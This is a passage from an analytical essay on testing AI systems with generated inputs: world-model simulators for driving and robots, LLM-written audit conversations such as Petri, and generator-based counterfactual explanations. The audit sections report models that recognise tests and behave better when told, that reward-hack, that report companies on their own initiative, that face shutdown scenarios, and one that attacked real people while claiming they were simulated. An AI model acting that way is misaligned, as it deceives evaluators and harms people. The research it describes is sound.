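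These descriptions are Waymo's own, and its announcement supports them with sample videos. It doesn't report how often the driving software makes the same decision in a real scene and a generated copy, or how many failures found in simulation later occurred on roads. Waymo may have collected these figures, but some of its simulations would still be hard to check because no recording shows how other drivers would have responded if the car had gone ahead.

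*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a driving planner's output on original camera images with its output on a simulator's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop matched on 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence that the simulator's rendering rarely changes the planner's behaviour on recorded scenes. But if the decisive moments of emergencies made up one frame in 200, the planner could respond differently in all of those frames and the decisions could still match on 99% of frames overall.

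Agreement on recorded frames is also weak evidence about long simulations. *HelloWorld* (2026) explains that once the simulated car leaves the recorded route, the driving model responds to generated images while the generator builds on its own earlier output. Both then face situations unlike the recording. To simulate a rare object, a user can edit it into the first frame, and the driving generator described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) can then animate it. The motion may look plausible and still be wrong, because video generators do poorly when researchers measure motion directly.

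### Policies that exploit simulator errors

A simulator's errors can harm or help a policy that has never encountered them. A competent policy may fail if an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling something else, as happened in one Veo video. The simulator may also move a cup with the gripper even though the fingers missed it, which could let a poor policy succeed.

Simulated scores are more misleading when developers use them to choose or train policies. A policy's simulated score is its real score plus the simulator's error for that policy, so choosing the highest score favours policies with large positive errors. Suppose 100 policies would each succeed in half of all real trials, and the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest simulated score would typically be about 75%, although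 that policy is no better than the rest. Training can make this worse because it adjusts the policy to raise its simulated score, whether or not its real score improves.

*HaWMPO* (2026) warns that policies trained this way can learn to exploit a generator's biases instead of learning movements that work on a real robot. It uses a separate model to estimate how reliable each generated episode is. *WoVR* (2026) instead shortens the stretches that the generator predicts and keeps the generator aligned with the policy as the policy changes during training.

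In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that ordinary accuracy checks on a generator poorly predicted whether policies trained in it would work outside it. The generator he studied predicts a four-legged robot's body movements instead of camera images. He trained walking policies in different versions of it, then tested them in a physics simulator he had built. All 18 versions he fine-tuned on new data predicted the robot's movements more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk properly.

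Singh also trained generators from scratch on ten recorded episodes of walking. Every policy trained in these generators either fell or stood still in the physics simulator. The robot never falls in the recordings, so the part of the generator that predicts falls had no falls to learn from. A policy could therefore learn, without penalty, movements that would topple the robot. The audit covers one simulated robot on flat ground, but it shows that training in a more accurate generator can produce a worse policy.

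A simulator that closely matches real results for existing policies may not do so for new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. For this reason, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing a simulator by searching for policies that can exploit it. Developers could then run the highest-scoring policies on a real robot to see whether they succeed there too.

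### Failures that generated scenes tend to miss

A generator can reveal a failure only if it produces the situation that causes it. An automatic search by Wiles and colleagues found that a green background raised ResNet-50's failure rate on Persian cats from 0.11% to 0.64%. When the team prompted Imagen for Persian cats walking in snow, the failure rate was 8.15%. The search had missed this more serious weakness, probably because Imagen seldom generated these cats in snow unless prompted. Imagen can also generate rare cases too often. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 real ones.

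Failures that depend on physical contact are also easy to miss in generated videos. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with a physics simulator, using four policies on three tasks. Its baseline generators often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, which raised apparent success rates, especially for the weakest policies. If a policy's success rate in the simulator was x, its rate in the videos was about 0.919x + 0.087, so a 10% success rate would appear as about 18%, and a 90% rate as about 91%. The paper's own generator reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

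Generators also tend to understate the effect of small changes to a scene. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar RoboTwin scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply, then measured each difference again with new runs. The seven generators they tested understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four generators showed the policy doing better after the turn, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 points.

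Short tests, such as Veo's eight-second episodes, can miss failures that develop slowly. Tests can also miss failures that depend on events the generator never learned to show. Singh's recordings contained no falls, and the driving recordings used by Rupprecht and colleagues probably contained few collisions. Even a generator that can produce a collision may not show how people would act just before it. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, other road users follow their recorded paths, so the test cannot reveal a failure that begins when another driver brakes or swerves in response to the simulated car.

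## Do test conversations written by language models resemble real use?

Developers also test language models in simulated settings, where a second language model writes everything the probed model reads. This includes the scenario, the user's messages and the results returned when the probed model opens a file or searches a database. Such tests are inexpensive and can cover situations that few real users have encountered. But the probed model may detect from the text that it is in a test and behave differently than it would with a real user.

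The approach goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the questions for 154 test sets. Crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, which is known as *sycophancy*. Most of the questions were short enough for a person to check quickly, but a long conversation that changes with each of the probed model's replies is much harder to check.

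### How Petri runs a test

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in whole conversations. Anthropic has used it to look for harmful or deceptive tendencies in every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides the probed model, Petri uses an *auditor*, which is the generator here, and a *judge*. Both are language models. A test runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes in ordinary language the situation and the behaviour to explore.
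2. The auditor plans the conversation. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer normally gives a model, and defines the tools that the probed model can use.
3. The auditor sends a message in the role of the user. If the probed model calls a tool, for example to read some emails, the auditor writes the emails.
4. The auditor reads each reply and decides what to do next. It can also go back to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction.
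5. The judge scores the finished transcript for deception, sycophancy and other traits, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In one group of tests, the auditor gave the model being tested a routine task at a fictional company, such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Several models tried to report the company on their own initiative. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported wrongdoing less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and they usually reported it less when the company's leaders were not involved.

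Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they may be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. If so, the result depends partly on how the auditor writes the scenario. Real company files seldom read like dramatic stories, so the same models might react to them less strongly.

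### Comparing tests with real transcripts

A language model can write that a scenario looks staged and choose its next action accordingly. Poor realism can therefore change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure, often by making the model look safer than it is. Unrealistic images can also make a classifier give odd answers, but the classifier doesn't reason about why it was shown them.

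Following earlier work by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two kinds of clues that a conversation is a test. Some come from the simulated environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns inconsistent results. Others come from the task itself, which may give the model unusual authority or contradictory goals. A better auditor can remove the clues in the environment, but changing the task to remove its clues would often remove the situation that the test is about.

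The new version added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and has the auditor rewrite any that look unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions, adding concrete background and varied names and places. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. These are relative reductions, so 47.3% could mean a drop from 40% of transcripts to 21%, or from 4% to 2%. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, the classifier is off by default and uses a minimum realism score of 0.6 when a user switches it on. Two published Petri results may therefore come from conversations of quite different quality.

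Counting how often a model says it suspects a test misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. Another way to measure realism is to show a model the finished transcript and ask how realistic it looks. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real conversations as tests. Its scores also clustered around a few values, which makes small improvements in realism hard to detect.

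They preferred a third measure, the *realism win rate*. A judge model compares a test transcript with a real one and picks which is the test. They repeat this with many real transcripts, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly. If the judge guessed at random, the win rate would be about 50%.

The team tried this on audits for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. In each scenario, the probed model was told to fix a program that could not pass one of its tests, and not to edit the tests. The average win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything, and 32.8% when it could copy system prompts, tool definitions and program code from real use. This is a large improvement, though the judge still recognised the test in about two-thirds of pairs.

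Real material helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In another scenario, the probed model received alerts that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real material, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the seed instruction in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding real material raised it only to 19.3%.

An auditor can get a low win rate even when its transcripts are realistic. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick conversations containing harmful requests as the tests. A perfect imitation of such a conversation would therefore score below 50% against ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the win rate depends on the judge as well as the transcript.

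The answer also depends on what counts as real use. One of the team's two comparison sets contained 25 transcripts from the first author's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The other contained 30 transcripts, 20 of them from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An audit that resembles one researcher's coding sessions may not resemble other programmers' work. The same approach did not make ordinary chats more realistic, so the gain from 4.6% to 32.8% applies only to coding.

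### What does a 96% suspicion rate mean?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of runs of one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

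Given the 96% figure, we can't safely assume that Mythos 5.2 behaved in that test as it would have if it hadn't suspected it was being tested. But the model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't measure how often doing so affected its behavior. The figure also comes from one test, so it isn't the rate for Petri audits or for evaluations in general.

The 96% rate in tests also doesn't measure how well the model can distinguish tests from real use. For that, researchers would need to know how often it considers that it might be in a test when talking with real users. If Mythos 5.2 did so in 90% of real conversations, the thought would be almost no evidence of a test, because it would be only 1.07 times as likely in a test as in real use. If the rate in real use were 1%, the thought would be 96 times as likely in a test.

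Kissane and colleagues had two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answer the first messages of real WildChat conversations that contained harmful requests. About 1% of the time, the models' output mentioned that the conversation might be a test. That rate is low, but a single opening message contains fewer possible signs of a test than a long task with tools.

Models can also grow more suspicious during training that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares an early and a late version of a model from the same run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The rate of test awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. The late version also speculated about what the scoring would reward, so the training may have taught it to look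 for a grader.

Anthropic uses another method to look for a model's unvoiced suspicion that it is being tested. An investigating model examines readouts of the probed model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

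The 43% and 96% figures measure different things, so the first doesn't correct the second. The thought of being tested might occur in nearly every run but affect a choice in fewer than half. The choice could also be trivial, such as wording an answer more carefully. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. I think that criticism is fair, because readers need that estimate to know how far to adjust the audit scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem, listing among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

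### Does suspicion change what models do?

An experimenter can test this by telling the model it is being tested and changing nothing else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The added line said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

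The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one task, and peralice describes the work as tentative. The line also mentions behaviour, so it may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. The 34% also comes from an artificial task, and if the model was already suspicious in some of those runs, its rate with real users could be higher.

Making a test more realistic is a less direct experiment, and its results are mixed. When Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate of their reward hacking audits from 4.6% to 32.8%, Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more, but the error margins were wide. Sonnet 4.5 may behave the same way in and out of tests, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure of its situation,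 in which case this increase in win rate would have no effect.

Greater realism can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to suspicion. In Petri 2.0, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the more realistic scenarios placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation, among mundane material, and some models missed it. From the scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that these models behave better when they think a situation is real.

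The same uncertainty affects comparisons between generations of models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had become better at recognising evaluations. Either explanation would fit lower rates of bad behaviour in the same tests. Repeating peralice's comparison on each model would help, since a model that had improved through training should behave well whether or not it is told about the test.

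The dispute followed an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the AISI security test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. As in the original incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

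A model that suspects it is in a simulation can be wrong, so its suspicion doesn't excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But if a model suspects a test and behaves well, the evaluator learns little about how it would have behaved without that suspicion.

### Starting from real conversations

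A developer can test a model on real conversations instead of trying to make invented ones more convincing. OpenAI described this approach in December 2025 and called it *production evaluations*. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for bad behaviour in the new answers. The user's messages are real, so there is no unconvincing simulated user for the new model to detect.

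Replaying real conversations also gives the developer a forecast it can check. If 12 in 10,000 replayed answers contain a false claim about having used a tool, the developer can compare that rate with the rate in the new model's traffic after release. The forecast could be wrong even if every replayed message was real. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and users might have responded differently to the new model's replies. People may also bring new kinds of tasks to a more capable model. Replaying only the last answer also misses problems that build up over several of the new model's replies.

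Tasks with tools are harder to replay. If a new model runs a different command from the old one, the recording contains no result for it, so someone has to recreate the original system or use a generator to simulate the result. Simulated results can bring back the inconsistencies that lead models to treat a conversation as a possible test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) likewise advises software developers to give models realistic tool responses and data. Dish, an add-on to Petri, is meant to reduce the problem by imitating a model's real operating conditions, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*.

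In its investigation of Mythos 5, AISI worked in the opposite direction, from a real event to a simulation. The simulations reproduced both the attacks and the faulty reasoning of the original, and other developers' models gave similar results. This supports using simulations to study a known failure. It is weaker evidence that they would have predicted the failure, since the team already knew what to rebuild. The original event also took place during an evaluation rather than in ordinary use.

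### Few themes and rare behaviours

A replay covers only situations that have already come up. Invented scenarios can cover others, but they reflect the habits of the auditor, the model that writes them. While reviewing transcripts for Petri 2.0, Anthropic found that auditors repeatedly did things that would not happen in real use and tended to fill gaps in vague seed instructions with unrealistic details. Anthropic added constraints against these patterns, added 70 seeds for a total of 181, and ran every seed with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. A second auditor is a good safeguard against one model's quirks, but both work from the same seeds and may share habits learned from similar text.

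Running the same scenario many times adds less information than the number of transcripts suggests. Suppose n audits come in groups of m from the same scenario, and a share ρ of the variation in their scores lies between scenarios. For estimating an average over situations in general, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated audits. Kissane and colleagues ran 50 reward hacking audits, ten for each of five scenarios. If ρ were 0.5, those 50 would be worth about nine. They would still be useful for comparing two versions of the auditor on the same five scenarios, which was the team's main purpose.

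The mix of seeds also affects the average score. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of its runs on 2 of the 181 seeds and never on the others, for an overall rate of about 0.6%. If the researchers add ten more seeds like those two, the rate rises to 3.1% although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic calls the frequency of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models instead of relying on the absolute scores. But a different mix could also change how the models rank if they have different weaknesses.

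Rare behaviours are even harder to measure. The Petri 2.0 comparison had 362 transcripts per model, from 181 seeds and two auditors. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, its true rate on that mix of scenarios could still be as high as about 0.8% (at 95% confidence), or 8,000 in every million conversations. This calculation treats the transcripts as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Replaying real conversations has a similar limit, since even a large set will probably miss a one-in-a-million behaviour.

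The auditor can find rare behaviours faster because it adapts to the model's replies and tries several branches, but this also makes the results harder to convert into a rate. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in each of eight branches, it will appear at least once in 34% of audits. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues wouldn't solve this, because it needs test queries that resemble later ones, and scenarios designed to elicit a behaviour aren't a random sample of real use.

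To estimate how often a behaviour will occur after release, a developer needs both the frequency of each situation s and the model's response to it:

rate in use = Σₛ (share of real conversations in situation s) × (probability of the behaviour in s)

Real conversations are the better source for estimating how often a situation arises, and simulated ones can help estimate how the model behaves in it when real examples are too few. If 3 in 100,000 conversations gave a model evidence of a company's wrongdoing, and the model reported the company in 20% of realistic tests, we would expect about 6 reports per million conversations. If the model reported half as often in the tests because it suspected it was being tested, the true figure would be about 12 per million.

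## When does an explanation describe the generator instead of the model?

Besides looking for failures, researchers use generated inputs to explain individual decisions. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of an input that makes the probed model give a different answer. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the counterfactual might be the same application with monthly spending 10% lower, which the model accepts. For an image classifier, the counterfactual is an edited picture, and people treat its differences from the original as clues to what the classifier relies on. When a generator produces the edited picture, some of those differences may come from the generator.

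An explanation is *plausible* if it agrees with real data, and *faithful* if it agrees with what the probed model has learned. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, and a researcher wants to change a photograph of a horse on a beach so that the classifier labels it "cow". A plausible counterfactual would show a cow, while a faithful one might show the same horse on grass.

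*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines plausibility and faithfulness in terms of distributions. A counterfactual for a target class y⁺ is plausible if it follows p(x | y⁺), the distribution of real inputs in that class, and faithful if it follows p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the model, with parameters θ, has learned for the class. The better the model has learned the real data, the closer the two distributions are.

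### Searching a generator instead of the pixels

Most programs that look for counterfactuals minimise a sum of two terms:

loss(M(f(z)), y⁺) + λ cost(f(z))

M is the probed model, and the first term is small when M gives the target answer. The second term is usually the distance from the original input, weighted by λ. The program adjusts z, and the function f turns z into an input. In the baseline method, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, f returns z unchanged, so the program adjusts the pixels directly.

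In xGEMs, Joshi and colleagues' method, f is a generator's decoder. An encoder turns the original image into a latent vector. The program then adjusts the vector in small steps, decoding it after each one, until the classifier's label changes. REVISE, a 2019 method by some of the same researchers, also searches latent vectors.

A decoder limits which properties of the classifier can affect the result. Let g be the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix of how much each pixel changes with each latent variable. The gradient with respect to the latent vector is Jᵀg, which omits any part of g orthogonal to the pixel changes that small changes in the latent vector can produce.

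For MNIST, Joshi and colleagues generated 784-pixel images from 100 latent numbers, so near any image the search can move in at most 100 of 784 independent directions. If the classifier's gradient had no preferred direction, only about 13% of its squared length would lie in those 100. A classifier might respond strongly to a bright pixel in one corner, but if no training digit had one, the decoder could not produce it and the search would miss the weakness. Joshi and colleagues wanted to exclude such changes because they were looking for realistic examples, but they list their reliance on the generator as a limitation.

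A generator can also make changes beyond those needed to switch the classifier's prediction. *LeapFactual* (2025) explains that an ordinary generator's latent space mixes class with style, so a search that turns one digit into another may alter the handwriting too. Generators that take the class as a separate input avoid this, but researchers have to retrain them for each new classifier.

### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

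Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple network to recognise MNIST digits, with an accuracy above 90%. They took a 9 that it labelled correctly and used three methods to turn it into a 7.

| Method | How it searches | What the result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Adjusts pixels and stays close to the original | Almost identical to the original 9 |
| Schut | Changes the most influential pixels until the classifier is confident | An adversarial example, meaning an image altered to fool a classifier |
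| REVISE | Adjusts the latent vector of a VAE | Much more like a real 7 |

The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so these probabilities do not indicate which image best explains the classifier. It labels the Wachter image a 7 even though the digit's shape has hardly changed. A reader who saw only the REVISE image would miss this and might conclude that the classifier recognises a 7 by its shape.

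The REVISE image probably looks natural mostly because of the VAE. A VAE trained only on digits tends to produce digit-like images whichever classifier guides the search. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that in such methods the generator, rather than the probed model, learns what realistic explanations look like.

Researchers can make realistic counterfactuals without a classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) compare two sets of medical images, such as healthy people and patients, and separate the features that both sets share from those specific to each. Swapping only the specific features turns a healthy image into a diseased one. He and Gori consider it an advantage that a classifier's biases affect the result less. That makes sense for studying a disease, but an auditor is looking for those biases, and a convincing change from healthy to diseased is no evidence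 that a classifier relies on the features that changed.

### How Altmeyer and colleagues measure faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues need samples of what a classifier has learned about a class. They get them from its *logits*, the scores it computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. They define the energy E(x | y⁺) as minus the logit of the target class, start from a random image and repeat a *Langevin step*:

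xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xⱼ | y⁺) + ε rⱼ

The middle term moves the image towards a higher logit, and rⱼ is random noise. With very small steps and unlimited time, the images would follow a distribution proportional to e^(−E). The team ran 500 steps and drew 10 samples for each counterfactual on its real datasets. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual x′ is its average distance from the n samples x̂ᵢ:

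unfaithfulness(x′) = (1/n) Σ dist(x′, x̂ᵢ)

Implausibility is the same average, calculated with real training examples from the target class instead.

The team also built ECCCo, a method that searches for faithful counterfactuals without a generator. It adds two penalties to the pixel search. The first is the counterfactual's energy. The second uses *conformal prediction*, which lists every label the model can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and penalises long lists. A variant, ECCCo+, searches a version of the data compressed by a simple linear method.

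The table gives results for data on California house prices. Lower numbers are better. The ordinary networks had learned only to classify, while the joint energy models had also learned to generate data.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Implausibility, joint energy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
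| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were almost equally plausible for joint energy models, which had learned to generate realistic data, and for ordinary networks, which had not. Their plausibility is therefore little help in telling which kind of model a researcher is looking at. ECCCo's counterfactuals were far less plausible for the ordinary networks, so they do help to tell the two apart. For the joint energy models, REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo, so a generator need not mislead people about a model that has itself learned what realistic data look like.

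### Weaknesses of the measure

It is doubtful that Langevin samples from ordinary classifiers show what the model has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues moved the image by the full gradient at each step and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. At that step size, the Langevin formula requires a standard deviation of about 1.41, roughly 140 times as much. With so little noise, the procedure mostly raises the logit, much like activation maximisation, which tends to end at fooling examples. A "faithful" 7 may therefore be one that resembles meaningless images with a high score for 7. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler is biased.

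Logits also contain information that has no effect on a classifier's answers. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 7 and 5. Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities for every image but have different energies and different "learned" distributions. Ordinary training doesn't determine the energies because its loss depends only on the probabilities. Joint energy models are also trained with an objective that constrains the energy, so the measure makes more sense for them.

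On MNIST, unfaithfulness scores barely differed between methods. For the simple network, average unfaithfulness ranged from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE, while implausibility ranged from 0.301 to 0.420. For a convolutional network, ECCCo, ECCCo+ and REVISE all scored 0.248 on unfaithfulness. We would expect such similar scores if the samples were nearly meaningless, because every digit would then be about equally far from them.

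ECCCo also has a built-in advantage because it and the sampler lower the same energy. With the ordinary networks in the housing test, removing the energy penalty raised ECCCo's unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 4.03, almost the same as Wachter's 4.04. Removing the conformal penalty raised it only to 3.70. Almost all of ECCCo's lead over Wachter therefore came from the energy penalty.

Averaging the distances is also a problem. Suppose a model's samples lie at the four corners of a square with sides of length 2. The empty centre is 1.41 from each corner. A counterfactual that exactly matches one corner has a higher average distance, 1.71, so it is rated less faithful than the centre, where the model puts no samples. The implausibility score has the same flaw, and it didn't always match how good the images looked to people. REVISE scored slightly better than ECCCo+ on MNIST, but the team thought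 ECCCo+ produced much better images.

### Planting a bias in a classifier

Researchers can test faithfulness directly by building a model with a known flaw and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Joshi and colleagues did this with two classifiers that distinguished black hair from blond in celebrity photographs. They trained one on all the black-haired and blond faces, and the other on a subset in which every black-haired person was a man and every blond person was a woman.

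The team used xGEMs to change each face until the classifier predicted the other hair colour. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had also changed.

| Original face | Gender changed, ordinary classifier | Gender changed, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
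| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |

Both classifiers used the same generator, so the generator alone cannot explain the rise from 17.0% to 43.2%. The test detected the planted bias, most clearly for blond women.

With the ordinary classifier, 45.5% of the black-haired men became women when their hair turned blond. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the blond faces were men, so the generator may have had too few blond men to learn from, or the classifier may have learned to associate blond hair with women. The 45.5% figure alone cannot show whether the bias came from the classifier or the generator.

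Whether a planted flaw shows up can also depend on what the generator can draw. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used counterfactuals to explain a classifier that was supposed to recognise smiles but could use a watermark as a shortcut. One counterfactual exposed the shortcut by making the watermark more opaque while leaving the mouth unchanged. A generator trained only on photographs without watermarks probably could not have produced that counterfactual.

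### Can people find an agent's blind spot?

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested both whether explanations contain the flaw and whether they help people. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, one of which couldn't see the part of the screen that shows the player's ship. The agents scored about the same, and people couldn't reliably tell them apart by watching them play.

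Like Rupprecht and colleagues, the team trained its generator on frames from the agent's own games. The generator produces a frame from two inputs, a compressed version of the original frame and the agent's probabilities for each action. Another network learns to predict those probabilities from the compressed frame, while the encoder that compresses the frame learns to make that prediction fail. The generator then has to rely on the probabilities for anything in the frame that affects the agent's choice. To make a counterfactual, the program adjusts the agent's internal state until another action becomes likely, and the generator produces a frame to match.

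In the first user study, 30 people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, the counterfactuals 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. The team found no statistically significant difference between the counterfactuals and real frames, but the gap of almost a point suggests that people noticed some faults.

In the second study, 60 people tried to identify the flawed agent, first from videos and then with explanations. Half saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw real frames in which the agent had chosen a different action. The program picked these frames from 25 million recorded ones by similarity to the original.

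| Result | Generated frames (30 people) | Real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent from the videos | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Identified it after seeing explanations | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Also named the correct flaw | 60% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% could be chance, but real frames clearly didn't help much. Even among 25 million frames, the closest match often differed in many ways at once, with extra aliens or a ship in another place. In the generated frames, the flawed agent's ship never moved, which fits an agent that cannot see the ship.

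The result is weaker because the two agents' generators used different values for one setting. Olson and colleagues raised it from the usual 50 to 100 for the flawed agent to make the changes in its frames easier to see, so people might have noticed a difference in drawing style instead of a difference between the agents. Style is a less likely explanation for the 60% who named the ship as the blind spot, but using the same setting for both agents would have removed the doubt.

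The generator also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the agent. In Seaquest, it once drew two submarines, although its training frames never contained more than one. The finished frame shows only how the generator renders a change inside the agent, because the search doesn't feed the frame back to the agent to check whether it would take the new action.

### Changes that come after the classifier has switched

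Newer methods mostly use diffusion models. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. DiME adds noise to an image, then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. ACE starts with an invisible adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a visible one. DVCE steers with the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, and adjusts that gradient towards the probed classifier's when the two differ. A DVCE picture can therefore reflect the diffusion model and both classifiers. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not use the second classifier.

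Sevellec and colleagues' own generator learns to move an image directly from one class to another. It trains on pairs of similar-looking images that the classifier labels differently, such as "frog" and "ship", and an extra term in the training loss rewards it for changing the classifier's label. In their test on small colour photographs, the classifier was 94.8% accurate. Two classifiers with that accuracy must agree on at least 89.6% of the test images, so most of the training pairs would probably be much the same for either one. Much of what the generator learns is therefore how frogs differ from ships in general.

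The team also published the steps between the original picture and the counterfactual for 11 images. In most of them, the classifier switched to the target class early, and the remaining steps made the picture more convincing. A reader who sees only the first and last pictures may attribute all the differences to the classifier, though many arose after its prediction had changed.

Stopping as soon as the answer changes avoids this, but often leaves little to see. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, show the result at several points. Their method, Mirror-CFE, works with the features z that the classifier computes just before its final decision. In that space, the boundary between two classes is flat, with the equation w·z + b = 0. The program moves the original features zₛ straight through it:

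z_k = zₛ − 2k (w·zₛ + b) w / ‖w‖²

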